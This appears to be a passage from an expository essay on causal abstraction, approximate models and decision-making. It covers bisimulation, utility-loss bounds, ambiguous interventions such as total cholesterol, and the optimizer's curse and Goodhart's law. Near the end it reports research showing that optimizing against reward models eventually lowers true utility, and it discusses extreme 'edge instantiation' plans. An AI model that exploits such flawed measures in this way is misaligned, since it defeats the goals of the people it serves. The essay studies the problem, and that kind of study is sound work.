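Another solution, from research on sequential decisions, is to build reward into the definition of abstraction. The standard model in this field is the Markov decision process (MDP), in which each action in each state yields a reward and leads to other states with certain probabilities. Two states are bisimilar if every action yields the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. An MDP homomorphism is more flexible because it also translates actions, so turning left in one half of a symmetrical maze can correspond to turning right in the other. With either kind of abstraction, an optimal policy for the smaller model remains optimal when translated back to the larger one.

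A bisimulation of the pump model would never merge (2, 8) with (5, 5) once the agent cares about the wetland, because their rewards differ. But the coarse model is then tailored to one reward function, so the modeller may have to start again if the agent's preferences change. The causal abstraction with S and Y, by contrast, works for every utility function on the total and the level.

An agent that has just moved to a finer model also faces a more basic obstacle. To check whether two fine-grained states are bisimilar, it has to know their rewards, but its utility function covers only coarse states. It could pull the utility function back along τ to get those rewards, but only if it had already chosen τ.

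### How much an approximate abstraction can cost

Few real abstractions are exact, so it is useful to know how much utility an error can cost. Let α be the largest distance, over all allowed interventions, between the high-level model's prediction and the abstracted low-level outcome. Distance here means the smallest average distance that one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose also that U_H changes by at most K for each unit of distance between high-level states. Moving probability an average distance of α can then change the expected utility by at most Kα, so

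|EU_L(i) − EU_H(ω(i))| ≤ Kα.

Now suppose the agent chooses a plan c because its image has the highest expected utility in the coarse model, while the best plan in the fine model is b. Then

EU_L(b) ≤ EU_H(ω(b)) + Kα ≤ EU_H(ω(c)) + Kα ≤ EU_L(c) + 2Kα.

The first and last inequalities use the bound above, and the middle one holds because the agent preferred c in the coarse model. The agent therefore loses at most 2Kα. This bound has a factor of two because the error can make the best plan look worse than it is and the chosen plan look better than it is.

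For the agent that cares only about the water level, suppose that the level always stays between 8 and 12. The slope of −(Y − 10)² is steepest at the ends of that range, where its magnitude is 4, so K = 4. If an unmodelled leak always lowers the level by 0.1, then α = 0.1. Under the bound, expected utilities are off by at most Kα = 0.4 and the agent loses at most 2Kα = 0.8. It actually loses only 0.01, because it sets the total to 10 instead of 10.1 and the utility function is nearly flat around its peak. The leak also affects all plans in the same way, and the loss comes close to 2Kα only when the errors happen to make the wrong plan look better.

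The bound does not help if utility jumps. If the reservoir floods a village whenever the level exceeds 12, utility drops sharply between 11.99 and 12.01, and no finite K covers that drop. A tiny error in the coarse model could then lead to a large loss of utility.

We can extend the bound to utility functions that are not constant on fibres. Suppose low-level utilities differ by at most δ within any fibre, and let U_H(v) be the midpoint of their range. Using U_H in place of the true utility adds an error of at most δ/2 to each plan, so the agent loses at most 2Kα + δ. Coarse planning is therefore safe if people care only slightly about the details the abstraction omits. In the wetland example, X₁ can be anything from 0 to 10 when the total is 10, so δ is at least 10 and the guarantee is nearly useless.

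### Whether the best action stays best

The closest published results are about multi-armed bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among actions and has to learn their average rewards by trying them. *Causally Abstracted Multi-armed Bandits* (Zennaro, Bishop and colleagues, 2024) uses a causal abstraction to link two such problems, one fine and one coarse, each with its own causal model and reward variable.

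They use two measures of error. The first, e, is the largest distance between the coarse model's reward distribution and the fine model's after abstraction. The second, s, measures how far the abstraction shifts the rewards, for instance by rounding them. They prove that the expected reward of a fine action differs from that of its coarse image by at most e + s. Here e corresponds to Kα, with K equal to 1 because the reward is itself the utility. The bound for a pulled-back utility doesn't include s, since each low-level state takes the utility of its image.

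They also prove that even an exact abstraction can fail to map the best fine action to the best coarse one. In their first counterexample, a treatment and an outcome can each be 0 or 1, and the reward is the value of the outcome. Treatment 0 has an expected reward of 0.62 and treatment 1 has 0.38. The coarse model has the same numbers, but the abstraction swaps the labels of both the treatments and the outcomes. All the probabilities still match, so the abstraction is exact, but it maps the better fine treatment to the worse coarse one.

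In the second counterexample, the abstraction must preserve the order of outcomes, which rules out such swaps. The fine outcomes are worth 1, 1.1 and 1.2. Treatment 0 produces them with probabilities 0.25, 0.35 and 0.4, and treatment 1 with probabilities 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. The expected rewards are 1.115 and 1.1, so treatment 0 is better. The coarse model merges the two lower outcomes into one worth 0 and makes the top outcome worth 1. The expected rewards in the coarse model are 0.4 and 0.45, so treatment 1 is better there.

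Neither example contradicts the earlier derivation, because neither uses a pulled-back utility. With the swapped labels, the fine utility corresponds to a coarse utility of 1 minus the outcome, but the reward in the coarse problem is the outcome itself. With the merged outcomes, the fine utility is not constant on fibres, because 1 and 1.1 map to the same coarse outcome. The only coarse utilities under which treatment 0 is better are those that rank the merged low outcomes above the top one. For instance, values of 1.235 for the merged outcomes and 0.935 for the top one reproduce both expected rewards. Such a coincidence is possible with a small set of interventions, but these values don't describe what the agent wants.

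Zennaro and colleagues also show that the best action stays best if e + s is less than half the gap between the best and second-best expected rewards. The errors then cannot close the gap, even if they lower the best expected reward and raise the second-best. The second counterexample is far from meeting this condition, because the gap is 0.015 and the abstraction lowers the expected reward of treatment 0 from 1.115 to 0.4.

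Their simulations suggest that the values attached to outcomes matter as much as the causal fit. One of their algorithms starts the coarse problem with reward estimates transferred from the fine one. When the fine outcomes were worth 0, 1 and 2, it did better than a standard algorithm that learned from scratch, but it did worse when they were worth 0.4, 0.5 and 10. Another, which copies the fine agent's choices, works best when the abstraction groups the best action with others that are nearly as good, which means δ is small where it matters most.

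These algorithms carry information from the fine problem to the coarse one. An agent that plans coarsely and acts in detail needs the reverse. *Using causal abstractions to accelerate decision-making in complex bandit problems* (Dyer, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) provides it. The paper proves that a fine action whose image is the best coarse action falls short of the best fine action by at most 2(s + e), a published counterpart of the 2Kα bound. It also shows that the image of the best fine action is at most 2(s + e) below the best coarse action. An agent can therefore try out the coarse actions with little effort, discard those more than 2(s + e) below the best, and experiment only with the fine actions that map to the rest. If its estimates are good enough, it will not discard the best fine action.

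Dyer and colleagues tested this method on a simulated epidemic. The fine model had ten communities of 100 people, and the agent had to choose one to lock down to minimise infections. The coarse model had four communities of 50 people and time steps four times as long. When the method ran 20 trials in the coarse model before 100 in the fine one, it did better than a standard algorithm that used only the fine model, as long as the threshold for discarding actions was small enough.

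The test was favourable because the best fine action corresponded to the best coarse action and strict thresholds rarely removed it. The proven threshold may also have been of little use here. The fine model adds up infections among 1,000 people and the coarse one among 200, over fewer time steps, so their average rewards probably differ a lot. Since s + e must be at least as large as that difference, a threshold of 2(s + e) would probably discard few actions or none. To get both the savings and the guarantee, an agent would need rewards on a common scale and a trustworthy limit on the errors. Dyer and colleagues suggest that a domain expert could sometimes supply such a limit, but concede that this may be unrealistic when the models are hard to interpret.

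## Goals stated over variables that can be set in more than one way

A doctor who tells a patient to lower their total cholesterol leaves open how to do it, and the effect on the patient's health may depend on whether the method lowers LDL, the harmful kind, or HDL, the protective kind. Spirtes and Scheines (2004) use total cholesterol as an example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*. They call the manipulation of a variable ambiguous when setting its value does not determine the values of the underlying variables that cause the outcome.

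### Two ways to reach the same cholesterol level

In their hypothetical population, HDL and LDL are each low or high, independently of one another. Total cholesterol is Low if both are low, High if both are high, and Medium otherwise. HDL also affects a separate illness, Disease 1. The last two columns give the probability of each illness.

| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Heart disease | Disease 1 |
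|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.32 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| High | High | High | 0.08 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

An intervention that brings total cholesterol to Medium could put the patient in either of the two middle rows. The probability of heart disease is 0.8 in one and 0.1 in the other, the worst and best figures in the table.

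An agent cannot predict the effect of its own intervention from population rates of heart disease alone. The overall rate is 0.48 × 0.4 + 0.32 × 0.8 + 0.12 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.3 = 0.484. Among people whose cholesterol happens to be Medium, it is 0.268/0.44, or about 0.61. This second rate is high because nearly three-quarters of the people at Medium have high LDL, but a drug need not produce the two combinations in those proportions. If 60% of the population had high HDL instead of 20%, the rate at Medium would be about 0.32, even though each combination would be as dangerous as before.

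In the case of Cheryl's banana, switching from observational to interventional probabilities gave the right answer. That doesn't work here because there are two interventions, each with its own probability.

A blood test can show whether the agent has met the goal "bring cholesterol to Medium", but the goal therefore has no single expected utility. If heart disease has a utility of −1 and its absence 0, meeting the goal has an expected utility of −0.1 or −0.8, depending on how the agent does it, while leaving the patient alone has one of −0.484. The patient's preferences do not cause this ambiguity. The wetland's owner cared which pump supplied the water, but this patient cares only about heart disease, which appears in both the coarse and the fine model, so the utility function is constant on fibres.

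### Why a randomised trial does not reveal the ambiguity

Suppose researchers randomly assign half of a group of patients to a drug that brings total cholesterol to Medium. The two halves are alike on average before treatment, so the researchers can attribute any later difference in heart disease to the drug. But all the treated patients take the same drug. If it produces high HDL and low LDL, the researchers will find a heart disease rate of about 0.1, and a larger trial will only make that estimate more precise. A doctor who reads that Medium cholesterol is safe might then prescribe a different drug that reaches the same total through high LDL, with a rate of 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines point out that the researchers could not tell from the trial that its result depended on how the drug changed total cholesterol.

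Observational data can give a clue that the trial doesn't. Among people at Medium, the rate of heart disease is 0.36 for those with Disease 1 and 0.77 for those without it, because Disease 1 is a sign of high HDL. So the total leaves out something related to heart disease. This is only a clue, since Disease 1 might itself protect the heart.

The same data can also lead to a wrong causal conclusion. A second illness, Disease 2, depends on LDL much as Disease 1 depends on HDL. Both illnesses are correlated with total cholesterol but not with each other. If total cholesterol caused Disease 1, the association between total cholesterol and Disease 2 would normally make the two illnesses correlated as well. Standard algorithms for inferring causes therefore return the result that manipulating total cholesterol has no effect on Disease 1. Yet bringing everyone's total cholesterol to Medium would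 change the rate of Disease 1 from 0.34 to either 0.2 or 0.9. When Spirtes and Scheines allow for ambiguous manipulations, four of the algorithms' six definite answers in this example become "can't tell".

### When the method makes no difference

In a second example, Spirtes and Scheines change only the probabilities of heart disease. These are now 0.1 at Low, 0.3 at Medium and 0.8 at High, whichever combination of HDL and LDL produces the total. Medium cholesterol therefore has a determinate effect on heart disease, 0.3, but its effect on Disease 1 is still either 0.2 or 0.9.

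So the same target can have a definite worth for one person and not for another. Medium is worth −0.3 to someone who cares only about heart disease, but either −0.5 or −1.2, depending on how it is set, to someone who thinks Disease 1 is equally bad. Caring about more outcomes can also remove an ambiguity. In the first example, the second person expects one illness on average either way, since 0.8 + 0.2 and 0.1 + 0.9 both equal 1.

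That is a numerical coincidence, and determinate effects can be coincidences too. Causal inference commonly assumes faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise only because numbers happen to match. Spirtes and Scheines had to modify this assumption because their second example requires two probabilities to be exactly equal. No physical theory gives an agent reason to expect that the composition of total cholesterol won't matter, as one does for the molecular details behind a gas's temperature.

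### What an agent can do with an ambiguous goal

One option is to report the whole range, from 0.1 to 0.8. In the first example, the range doesn't determine how Medium ranks against Low and High, which have definite rates of 0.4 and 0.3. An agent that can control HDL and LDL separately can still use the range, by choosing the combination that gives 0.1. If somebody else will choose the method, perhaps with other aims, a cautious agent would compare the worst cases and pick High.

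Spirtes and Scheines also mention a Bayesian approach, which assigns probabilities to the underlying variables. If the method has probability p of producing high HDL and low LDL, the expected rate of heart disease at Medium is 0.8 − 0.7p. This is lower than the 0.3 at High only if p is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Equal probabilities give 0.45, and the proportions found in the population give 0.61. The decision therefore depends on p, which has to reflect the methods people will actually use. Hernán and VanderWeele, in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* (2011), examine a related problem with treatments that can be implemented in many ways, such as "prevention of obesity". An estimate from one study population may be a poor guide to decisions elsewhere if the mix of implementations differs.

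Averaging suits an agent that leaves the implementation to others, as with the reservoir. A hospital deciding whether to put a patient on the liver waiting list is in this position. Donated livers differ in quality, as *Estimating conditional survival benefit for the allocation of scarce resources* notes, and the hospital doesn't know which one the patient will get.

The agent could also refuse to answer. Spirtes and Scheines include "can't tell" among the acceptable replies, and it is better than giving 0.1 with no warning. But the agent still has to do something, and doing nothing has a rate of 0.484. Refusing also discards information. If Medium's rate ranged from 0.1 to 0.2, Medium would beat every alternative however it was implemented. Refusal is most useful when the agent can ask the person who set the goal what they wanted from it.

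The remaining option is to refine the variable. Bringing HDL to high and LDL to low gives a definite heart disease rate of 0.1. Refinement is the best option when the agent knows the relevant parts and can control them, but the refined variable may also be ambiguous. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Among mothers who start, some stop before three months, and some supplement breast milk. A definition that specified at least three months would still leave open whether the mother supplements.

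### The dispute over whether obesity shortens life

Epidemiologists have argued about this problem in the case of body mass index (BMI), a measure of weight relative to height. Hernán and Taubman (2008), in *Does obesity shorten life?*, criticised observational studies that link BMI to mortality for not specifying how people's BMI would change. Different methods might lead to different mortality even if they gave the same person the same BMI. Hernán and Taubman therefore argued that the studies violate a condition called consistency, which requires that a person who already has a BMI of 20 would have had the same outcome if somebody had set their BMI to 20. VanderWeele and Hernán (2013), in *Causal Inference Under Multiple Versions of Treatment*, discuss the closely related assumption that a treatment has only one version.

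Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016), in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*, illustrate Hernán and Taubman's argument with invented figures before criticising it. In their example, exercise prevents 100,000 deaths a year among obese people, diet prevents 50,000, a combination prevents 120,000 and liposuction prevents none. On Hernán and Taubman's view, there is then no single number of deaths that obesity causes.

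Better data would not settle this disagreement. *BMI and Mortality in UK Biobank* used genetic variants, which people inherit more or less at random, as a natural experiment and concluded that a higher BMI increases mortality. Someone who accepts Hernán and Taubman's argument could reply that the result shows what happens when genes raise BMI, and that losing weight through diet or surgery might affect mortality differently.

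Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, replied that do(obesity = x) describes a hypothetical minimal change, not a practical method. The change sets obesity to x and leaves everything else intact except what responds to obesity. He compared this to tyre pressure. Nobody can change the pressure without changing the volume, the temperature or the amount of gas, but it still makes sense to say that pressure affects how bumpy a ride is. Such claims are useful because they hold across many policies. If smoking had no effect on cancer, we could conclude that cigarette taxes would not reduce cancer, without studying each tax.

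Pearl's reply deals well with side effects. Exercise may benefit the heart whether or not a person loses weight, and his operator excludes that benefit. His reply deals less well with a variable whose value does not determine the person's physical state. Two people of the same height and weight can have different amounts of fat and muscle, so there is no single minimal way to change BMI. Pearl accepts that BMI is only a coarse proxy and says that obesity should ideally be a list of many factors. His example of a well-specified change is a 1% increase in the fat content of a particular muscle. In effect, he avoids the ambiguity by refining the variable. Similarly, do(HDL = high, LDL = low) has a definite effect on heart disease even if no drug is specified, while do(total = Medium) does not.

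An agent must also consider side effects, because it cannot perform Pearl's minimal intervention. It has to choose a diet, an exercise plan or an operation, and the patient gets all the effects of that choice. Pearl agrees that the effects of particular methods are legitimate quantities to study, and he suggests a separate operator for them. In *Educational note*, Pearce and Vandenbroucke later distinguished causes that are events, including actions, from causes that are states. An agent needs to know about both, because its goals often concern states that it can bring about only through actions.

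Vandenbroucke and colleagues object that Hernán and Taubman apply a double standard, because exercise also comes in versions, such as running, cycling and boxing, which may affect mortality differently. Running could mean sprinting or middle-distance running, and sprinting could mean 100 metres or 200, so the demand for a well-specified intervention may never end. They add that the method of intervention sometimes hardly matters, since several kinds of drug lower blood pressure through different mechanisms and the benefits are by and large the same. VanderWeele and others responded that interventions need only be well defined and don't have to be humanly feasible. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016) then asked, in their *Authors' Reply*, what makes an intervention well defined.

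In principle, an agent with a utility function can stop specifying a goal once all the remaining methods of achieving it have nearly the same expected utility. "Lower the patient's blood pressure" may be specific enough if the patient cares only about avoiding a stroke, but not if they also care about the drugs' side effects. In practice, Vandenbroucke and colleagues point out, people often don't know in advance whether the remaining differences matter. Even LDL may need to be specified further, since a passage Pearl reproduces from Wikipedia links smaller LDL particles to greater harm.

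### Ambiguity as a failure of exactness

Rubenstein and colleagues suggest that ambiguous manipulations arise from inexact transformations. In the first cholesterol example, do(HDL = high, LDL = low) and do(HDL = low, LDL = high) both fix the total at Medium and leave heart disease uncertain. In a coarse model that contains only the total and heart disease, both must correspond to do(total = Medium). An exact transformation would require the probability of heart disease under that intervention to be both 0.1 and 0.8, which is impossible, so the guarantee that a plan has the same expected utility in both models does not apply.

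A transformation can also be inexact without being ambiguous. If every implementation gives 0.3 and the coarse model predicts 0.5, the modeller only has to correct the number. But more accurate estimates can't remove an ambiguity. If one implementation gives 0.1 and another gives 0.8, the best compromise is 0.45, which is wrong by 0.35 for both.

Allowing only one way to reach Medium doesn't always solve the problem. Suppose the only available drug produces high HDL and low LDL, and the coarse model has to cover both treated and untreated people. In the untreated population, 26.8% of people have Medium cholesterol and heart disease. In the coarse model, setting their total to Medium changes nothing, because it is already Medium, so at least 26.8% of the population should have heart disease under do(total = Medium). With the drug, only 10% do, because it lowers LDL even in people whose total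 doesn't change. This is the violation of consistency that Hernán and Taubman had in mind.

Whether a transformation is exact also depends on which outcomes the coarse model includes. In the second example, a model with only total cholesterol and heart disease is exact as long as the agent sets both HDL and LDL or leaves both alone. Adding Disease 1 makes it inexact. An agent that only checked for exactness might accept the smaller model and miss that its treatment could give most patients Disease 1.

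### Variables that consist of their parts

Standard causal models also have trouble representing total cholesterol alongside HDL and LDL. If the model treats the total as an effect of the other two, do(total = Medium) replaces the equation for the total but leaves HDL and LDL as they were, so the predicted rate of heart disease stays at 0.484, as if someone had altered the number on a lab report. A standard model also allows any combination of interventions. *Causal Models with Constraints* (Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock, 2023) gives the example of setting LDL to 120, HDL to 70 and the total to 180, although 120 and 70 add up to 190.

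They add constraints, which specify the possible combinations of values. In their cholesterol model, diet determines HDL, LDL and a third kind, VLDL. The total has no equation, but a constraint makes it equal to the sum of the three. An intervention on LDL therefore also changes the total. An intervention on the total alone has no solution unless the chosen value matches the sum, because diet still fixes all three parts.

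Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock make such an intervention possible by introducing an operation that disconnects a variable from its equation without giving it a new value. Suppose a patient has HDL of 50, LDL of 120 and VLDL of 20, for a total of 190, and the goal is to lower the total to 160. If the agent disconnects only LDL, it falls to 90, which reduces the build-up of plaque in the arteries. If the agent disconnects only HDL, it falls to 20, which makes the build-up worse. If the agent disconnects all three, they can take any values that add up to 160, and the intervention is ambiguous in Spirtes and Scheines's sense. The goal of lowering the total to 160 therefore becomes definite once the agent specifies which parts may change.

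The same method works when the variables are alternative descriptions of one thing. Another of their examples is a point on a plane, which can be described by its ordinary coordinates or by its distance and angle from the origin. Suppose the point is at (3, 4) and someone wants to set its first coordinate to 4. The point moves to (4, 4) if the second coordinate stays fixed, to about (4, 5.33) if the angle does, and to (4, 3) if the distance does.

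In this framework, an intervention guarantees a result only if the result holds in every solution, which is a formal version of checking the whole range. With all three kinds of cholesterol disconnected, lowering the total to 160 does not guarantee less plaque, because plaque increases in some solutions. But an intervention with no solutions counts as guaranteeing every result, including contradictory ones. An agent that looked for plans guaranteed to make the patient healthy would therefore approve impossible plans unless it also checked that each plan had at least one solution.

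Constraints determine which implementations are possible but not how likely each one is, so they can't supply the probabilities an agent needs to average over implementations. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock also show how to combine a low-level and a high-level model into one, with the abstraction map as the constraint between them. An agent could then state a goal in high-level variables and see which low-level variables each way of achieving it would change. The combined model does not directly represent the set of allowed interventions, and it requires the abstraction map to hold exactly. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest also accepting states that nearly satisfy the constraints, which would suit variables such as health that have no exact formula.

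## Approximate abstractions under optimization

The prediction error of an approximate abstraction depends on what determines the low-level details. A coarse model of a room may predict well when ordinary heaters warm the room, but fail badly once an agent searches every possible way of warming it.

### Worst-case and average error

The bound on lost utility used a worst-case abstraction error α, which is the largest gap between the high-level model's predictions and the abstracted low-level outcomes. Beckers and colleagues define both a worst-case error of this kind and an average error.

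They calculate the worst-case error as follows:

worst-case error = max over allowed low-level interventions i of E[d(τ(L(u, i)), H(σ(u), ω(i)))].

As before, L and H give the states that the two models reach, and σ translates the outside factors u. The distance between high-level states is d, and the expectation is over u. If more than one σ is possible, the definition uses the one with the smallest error.

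Beckers and colleagues think this is often too strict, because people use abstractions partly to ignore rare low-level cases. Their example is setting a room to 70°F, or about 21°C. Nobody who does this considers superheating one corner and freezing the rest to get the right average kinetic energy. People also know something about how the heating works. For instance, it may have a fan that circulates the air, which makes fairly even temperatures likely.

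An intervention distribution represents this knowledge. It gives the probability of each low-level intervention, given the high-level intervention that it implements. The second kind of error averages over implementations and then takes the worst high-level intervention:

average error = max over high-level interventions j of the sum, over all i with ω(i) = j, of Pr(i | j) × E[d(τ(L(u, i)), H(σ(u), j))].

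Because of the maximum over j, an agent can rely on this figure for any thermostat setting, provided that the heating works as usual. Some definitions average more widely, such as the one in *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (Felekis, Zennaro and colleagues, 2023), which averages over all the interventions with equal weight. With 50 interventions, an average error of 0.1 could then include an error of 5 on one of them, so even choosing a thermostat setting might be risky.

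Both kinds of error also depend on the distance d. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of d open because researchers care about different variables, and one uninterested in a person's height can give height no weight. An agent should use a distance that gives weight to everything its utility depends on. Beckers and colleagues also define a version that measures the probability that the discrepancy exceeds some threshold, for people mainly concerned about serious errors.

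### When the agent chooses the implementation

The room can be divided into ten equal cells with one person in each. The coarse model has two variables, the mean temperature and the number of comfortable people, and it predicts that all ten will be comfortable at a mean of 21°C. Setting every cell to 21°C gives this mean, but so does setting one cell to 120°C and the other nine to 10°C, since (120 + 9 × 10)/10 = 21. The abstraction map sends both temperature patterns to the same mean temperature, but nobody is comfortable in the second.

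If ordinary heating produces the uneven pattern one time in a thousand and the even pattern otherwise, the average error is 0.01 people and the worst-case error is 10.

Suppose an agent has to bring the mean to 21 as cheaply as possible, and the uneven pattern is cheaper because it needs only one powerful burner. The coarse model predicts ten comfortable people either way, so the agent buys the burner and the error is 10 people, a thousand times the average. As with the reservoir's pumps, the average error over people's usual methods is no longer an accurate guide once the agent picks the method.

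The error can grow as the agent searches more widely. Suppose the agent draws N implementations at random from the intervention distribution and uses its favourite. The favourite's error cannot exceed the sum of all N errors, so its expected value is at most N times the average error. The expected error is therefore at most 0.1 people for ten draws and 10 for a thousand. If the agent always prefers the uneven pattern, a thousand draws give an expected error of about 6.3, because the pattern has a 63% chance of appearing at least once. Beckers and colleagues require every implementation to have a probability above zero, so a long enough search will reach the worst one.

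Averaging over the outside factors is safer because the agent does not control them. But an agent that sees the weather before it acts could still, in effect, choose the days when the coarse model is most wrong.

### Overrating the best-looking plan

Search can mislead an agent even if none of its options is strange. Suppose N plans are equally good and the agent's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. The agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, which is the one with the largest error. On average it overrates that plan by about 1.5σ if N is 10, 3.2σ if N is 1,000 and 4.9σ if N is 1,000,000. The growth is slow because the leading term is √(2 ln N) in the formula for the maximum used in *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026).

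Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). People who pick the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if each estimate is unbiased before they choose.

The size of the effect depends on how the errors are correlated and whether they are bounded. If every pair of errors has the same correlation ρ, each error is the sum of a part shared by all the plans and an independent part. *The graph alignment problem* (2024) uses this decomposition in a proof. The shared part changes every estimate equally, so it doesn't affect which plan the agent chooses, and the expected overrating is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). If the errors are bounded, the overrating cannot exceed the bound. The table gives the expected overrating in multiples of σ, using uniformly distributed errors for the bounded case.

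| Number of plans | Independent normal errors | Normal errors with correlation 0.75 | Independent bounded errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |

A shared error can still do harm when the agent compares its plans with doing nothing. If the coarse model overrates every way of heating the room by the same amount, the agent ranks them correctly but may heat the room when it should have done nothing.

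Heavy-tailed errors, which take extreme values much more often than normally distributed errors do, are far worse. Suppose the chance that an error exceeds x is 1/x² for every x above 1. These errors average 2, but the best-looking of 1,000 equally good plans is overrated by about 56, and the best-looking of a million by about 1,800.

The curse weakens when some plans really are better than others. In a simulation with three options and errors of standard deviation 1, Smith and Winkler found an expected disappointment of 0.85 when the options were equally good. This fell to 0.54 when the true values were one unit apart (corrected in Smith and Winkler 2007 from the 0.22 first reported). At three units apart it was 0.07, and the best option was chosen 98% of the time.

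An overrated plan can still be a good choice. Suppose the true values of a million plans are also normally distributed, and that both the values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 6.9 above average, and the true value of that plan will on average be half as far above average, about 3.4. The agent gets less than it expected, but much more than it would by picking a plan at random.

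Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy in which the agent starts with a prior distribution for the value of a typical plan and moves each estimate towards the prior mean, further if the estimate is less reliable. This can change the agent's choice if some estimates are more reliable than others; otherwise it corrects only the agent's expectations. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An ordinary plan has an estimate of 5 with an error standard deviation of 1, and an unusual plan has an estimate of 8 with an error standard deviation of 3. The adjusted values are 4 and about 2.5, so the agent should prefer the ordinary plan. *Valuing Winners* (2026) finds that the best correction depends on the decision-maker's objective, and it treats overestimation of the chosen option separately from regret.

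### When more optimization makes the outcome worse

The optimizer's curse is closely related to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the true goal, from a strong version, in which it is harmful. The paper proves that whether the law holds depends critically on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, and that long tails favour it.

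That work assumed that the discrepancy is independent of the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. They write the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ the discrepancy, and represent optimization as looking only at cases in which M exceeds a threshold m. If G and ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, then for large m

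E[G | M > m] ≈ m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With equal variances and no covariance, the goal rises half as fast as the measure, as it did for the million plans. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this situation benign. Among the selected cases, the correlation between M and G falls towards zero, but the goal keeps improving.

They assume that the goal varies more than the discrepancy, which ensures that a + c is positive. Without this assumption, even normally distributed errors can be harmful. If a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −m/4, so stronger selection makes the outcome steadily worse, because the most overestimated plans tend to be the bad ones.

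When the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and depends on the goal, selecting for a high measure can severely reduce the goal. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's examples, the goal is never negative and averages 1, and large discrepancies tend to occur when it is close to 0. If the discrepancy exceeds x with probability 1/x², selecting cases in which the measure exceeds 100 reduces the expected goal to about 0.0001.

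The heated room has this kind of dependence, because the coarse model's errors are tiny for ordinary temperature patterns and enormous for extreme ones. The agent can therefore get into trouble just by leaving the region where the model works, even without bad luck. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant classify this as an extremal Goodhart effect. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, uses the term "edge instantiation" for a similar problem, in which the option that scores highest on a simply stated goal often lies at an extreme of what is possible, where it is likely to violate wishes that nobody thought to state. For example, a person who asks for a cheap way to reach 21°C assumes that no part of the room will be at 120°C.

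Empirical evidence comes from reward models, neural networks trained to predict how people would judge an AI system's output. According to *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), Gao and colleagues found in 2023 that optimizing the scores of small reward models eventually reduced true utility. The 2024 paper reports light-tailed scores in the reward models it examined, and proves that light-tailed errors cannot cause such a decline if they are independent of utility. It therefore attributes the decline to dependence between error and utility. It hypothesizes that the outputs with the largest errors may have features that people dislike, and calls for more research.

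*Catastrophic Goodhart* also gives a small example of how dependence can do this. True value is normal with standard deviation 1. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 for plans whose value is within 1 of the average, and zero for all others. The error is therefore unbiased at every level of true value. But a very high score nearly always belongs to a mediocre plan with a lucky error, because truly excellent plans are much rarer. As selection gets stronger, the expected value of the chosen plan approaches 1 and stops there. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but plans near the top of the mediocre range need less luck, so selection favours them.)

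### Distributionally robust abstraction

Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions*, look for an abstraction that keeps working when conditions change. They estimate a distribution over the outside factors of each model, then consider every distribution within a certain distance of each estimate. Their method, DiRoCA, searches for the abstraction map with the lowest worst-case error across pairs of these distributions, one for each model. A distance of zero corresponds to an exact transformation, which uses a single distribution. As the distance grows, the condition approaches that of a uniform transformation, where the models must match under all distributions.

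The method did well when the researchers added noise to the test data. On images of coloured handwritten digits, its error was 215 with the radius their theory prescribes and 48 with the best radius they tried, compared with 471 for the best rival. On data from battery manufacturing, its error was 297 or 268, depending on the radius, compared with 320 for the best rival, a modest improvement given standard deviations of around 150. But in simulations with linear equations and little or no added noise, the method did slightly worse than a version without the adversary.

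However, this adversary controls only the outside factors, such as the weather or the draughts in the room. It could not choose an implementation, such as putting a burner in one corner. Felekis and colleagues assume that the intervention map ω is known and average the error over interventions to keep the computation practical. If the uneven pattern were one of 1,000 equally weighted interventions, its error would have a weight of only one thousandth in the average.

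The paper does test what happens when ω is wrong, by reassigning some low-level interventions to the wrong high-level ones. In a simulation of lung cancer diagnosis, the error was 305.5 without the adversary. DiRoCA's error was 459.1 with the prescribed radius and 304.1 with the best radius, which was about 36 times the prescribed one. The paper counts this as a success, but DiRoCA practically tied with the version without the adversary at the best radius and did much worse at the prescribed one.

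Their general definition leaves open how to combine errors across interventions, so a modeller could replace the average with a maximum, as Zennaro and colleagues do in their own measures. The maximum would cover an agent that picks the worst implementation on the list, but not one that picks an implementation nobody had listed.

### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to rely on the worst-case error. The 2Kα limit on lost utility is already based on it, so the limit holds however hard the agent searches. In the room, though, the worst case is that all ten people are uncomfortable, and a limit that allows for this is useless. The modeller can tighten the limit by restricting the allowed interventions, for example to those that keep every cell within 2 degrees of the mean. Giving the agent only a thermostat and a fan heater would enforce something close to this. But the restriction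 rules out better methods as well as worse ones, and the limit no longer holds if the agent gains new interventions.

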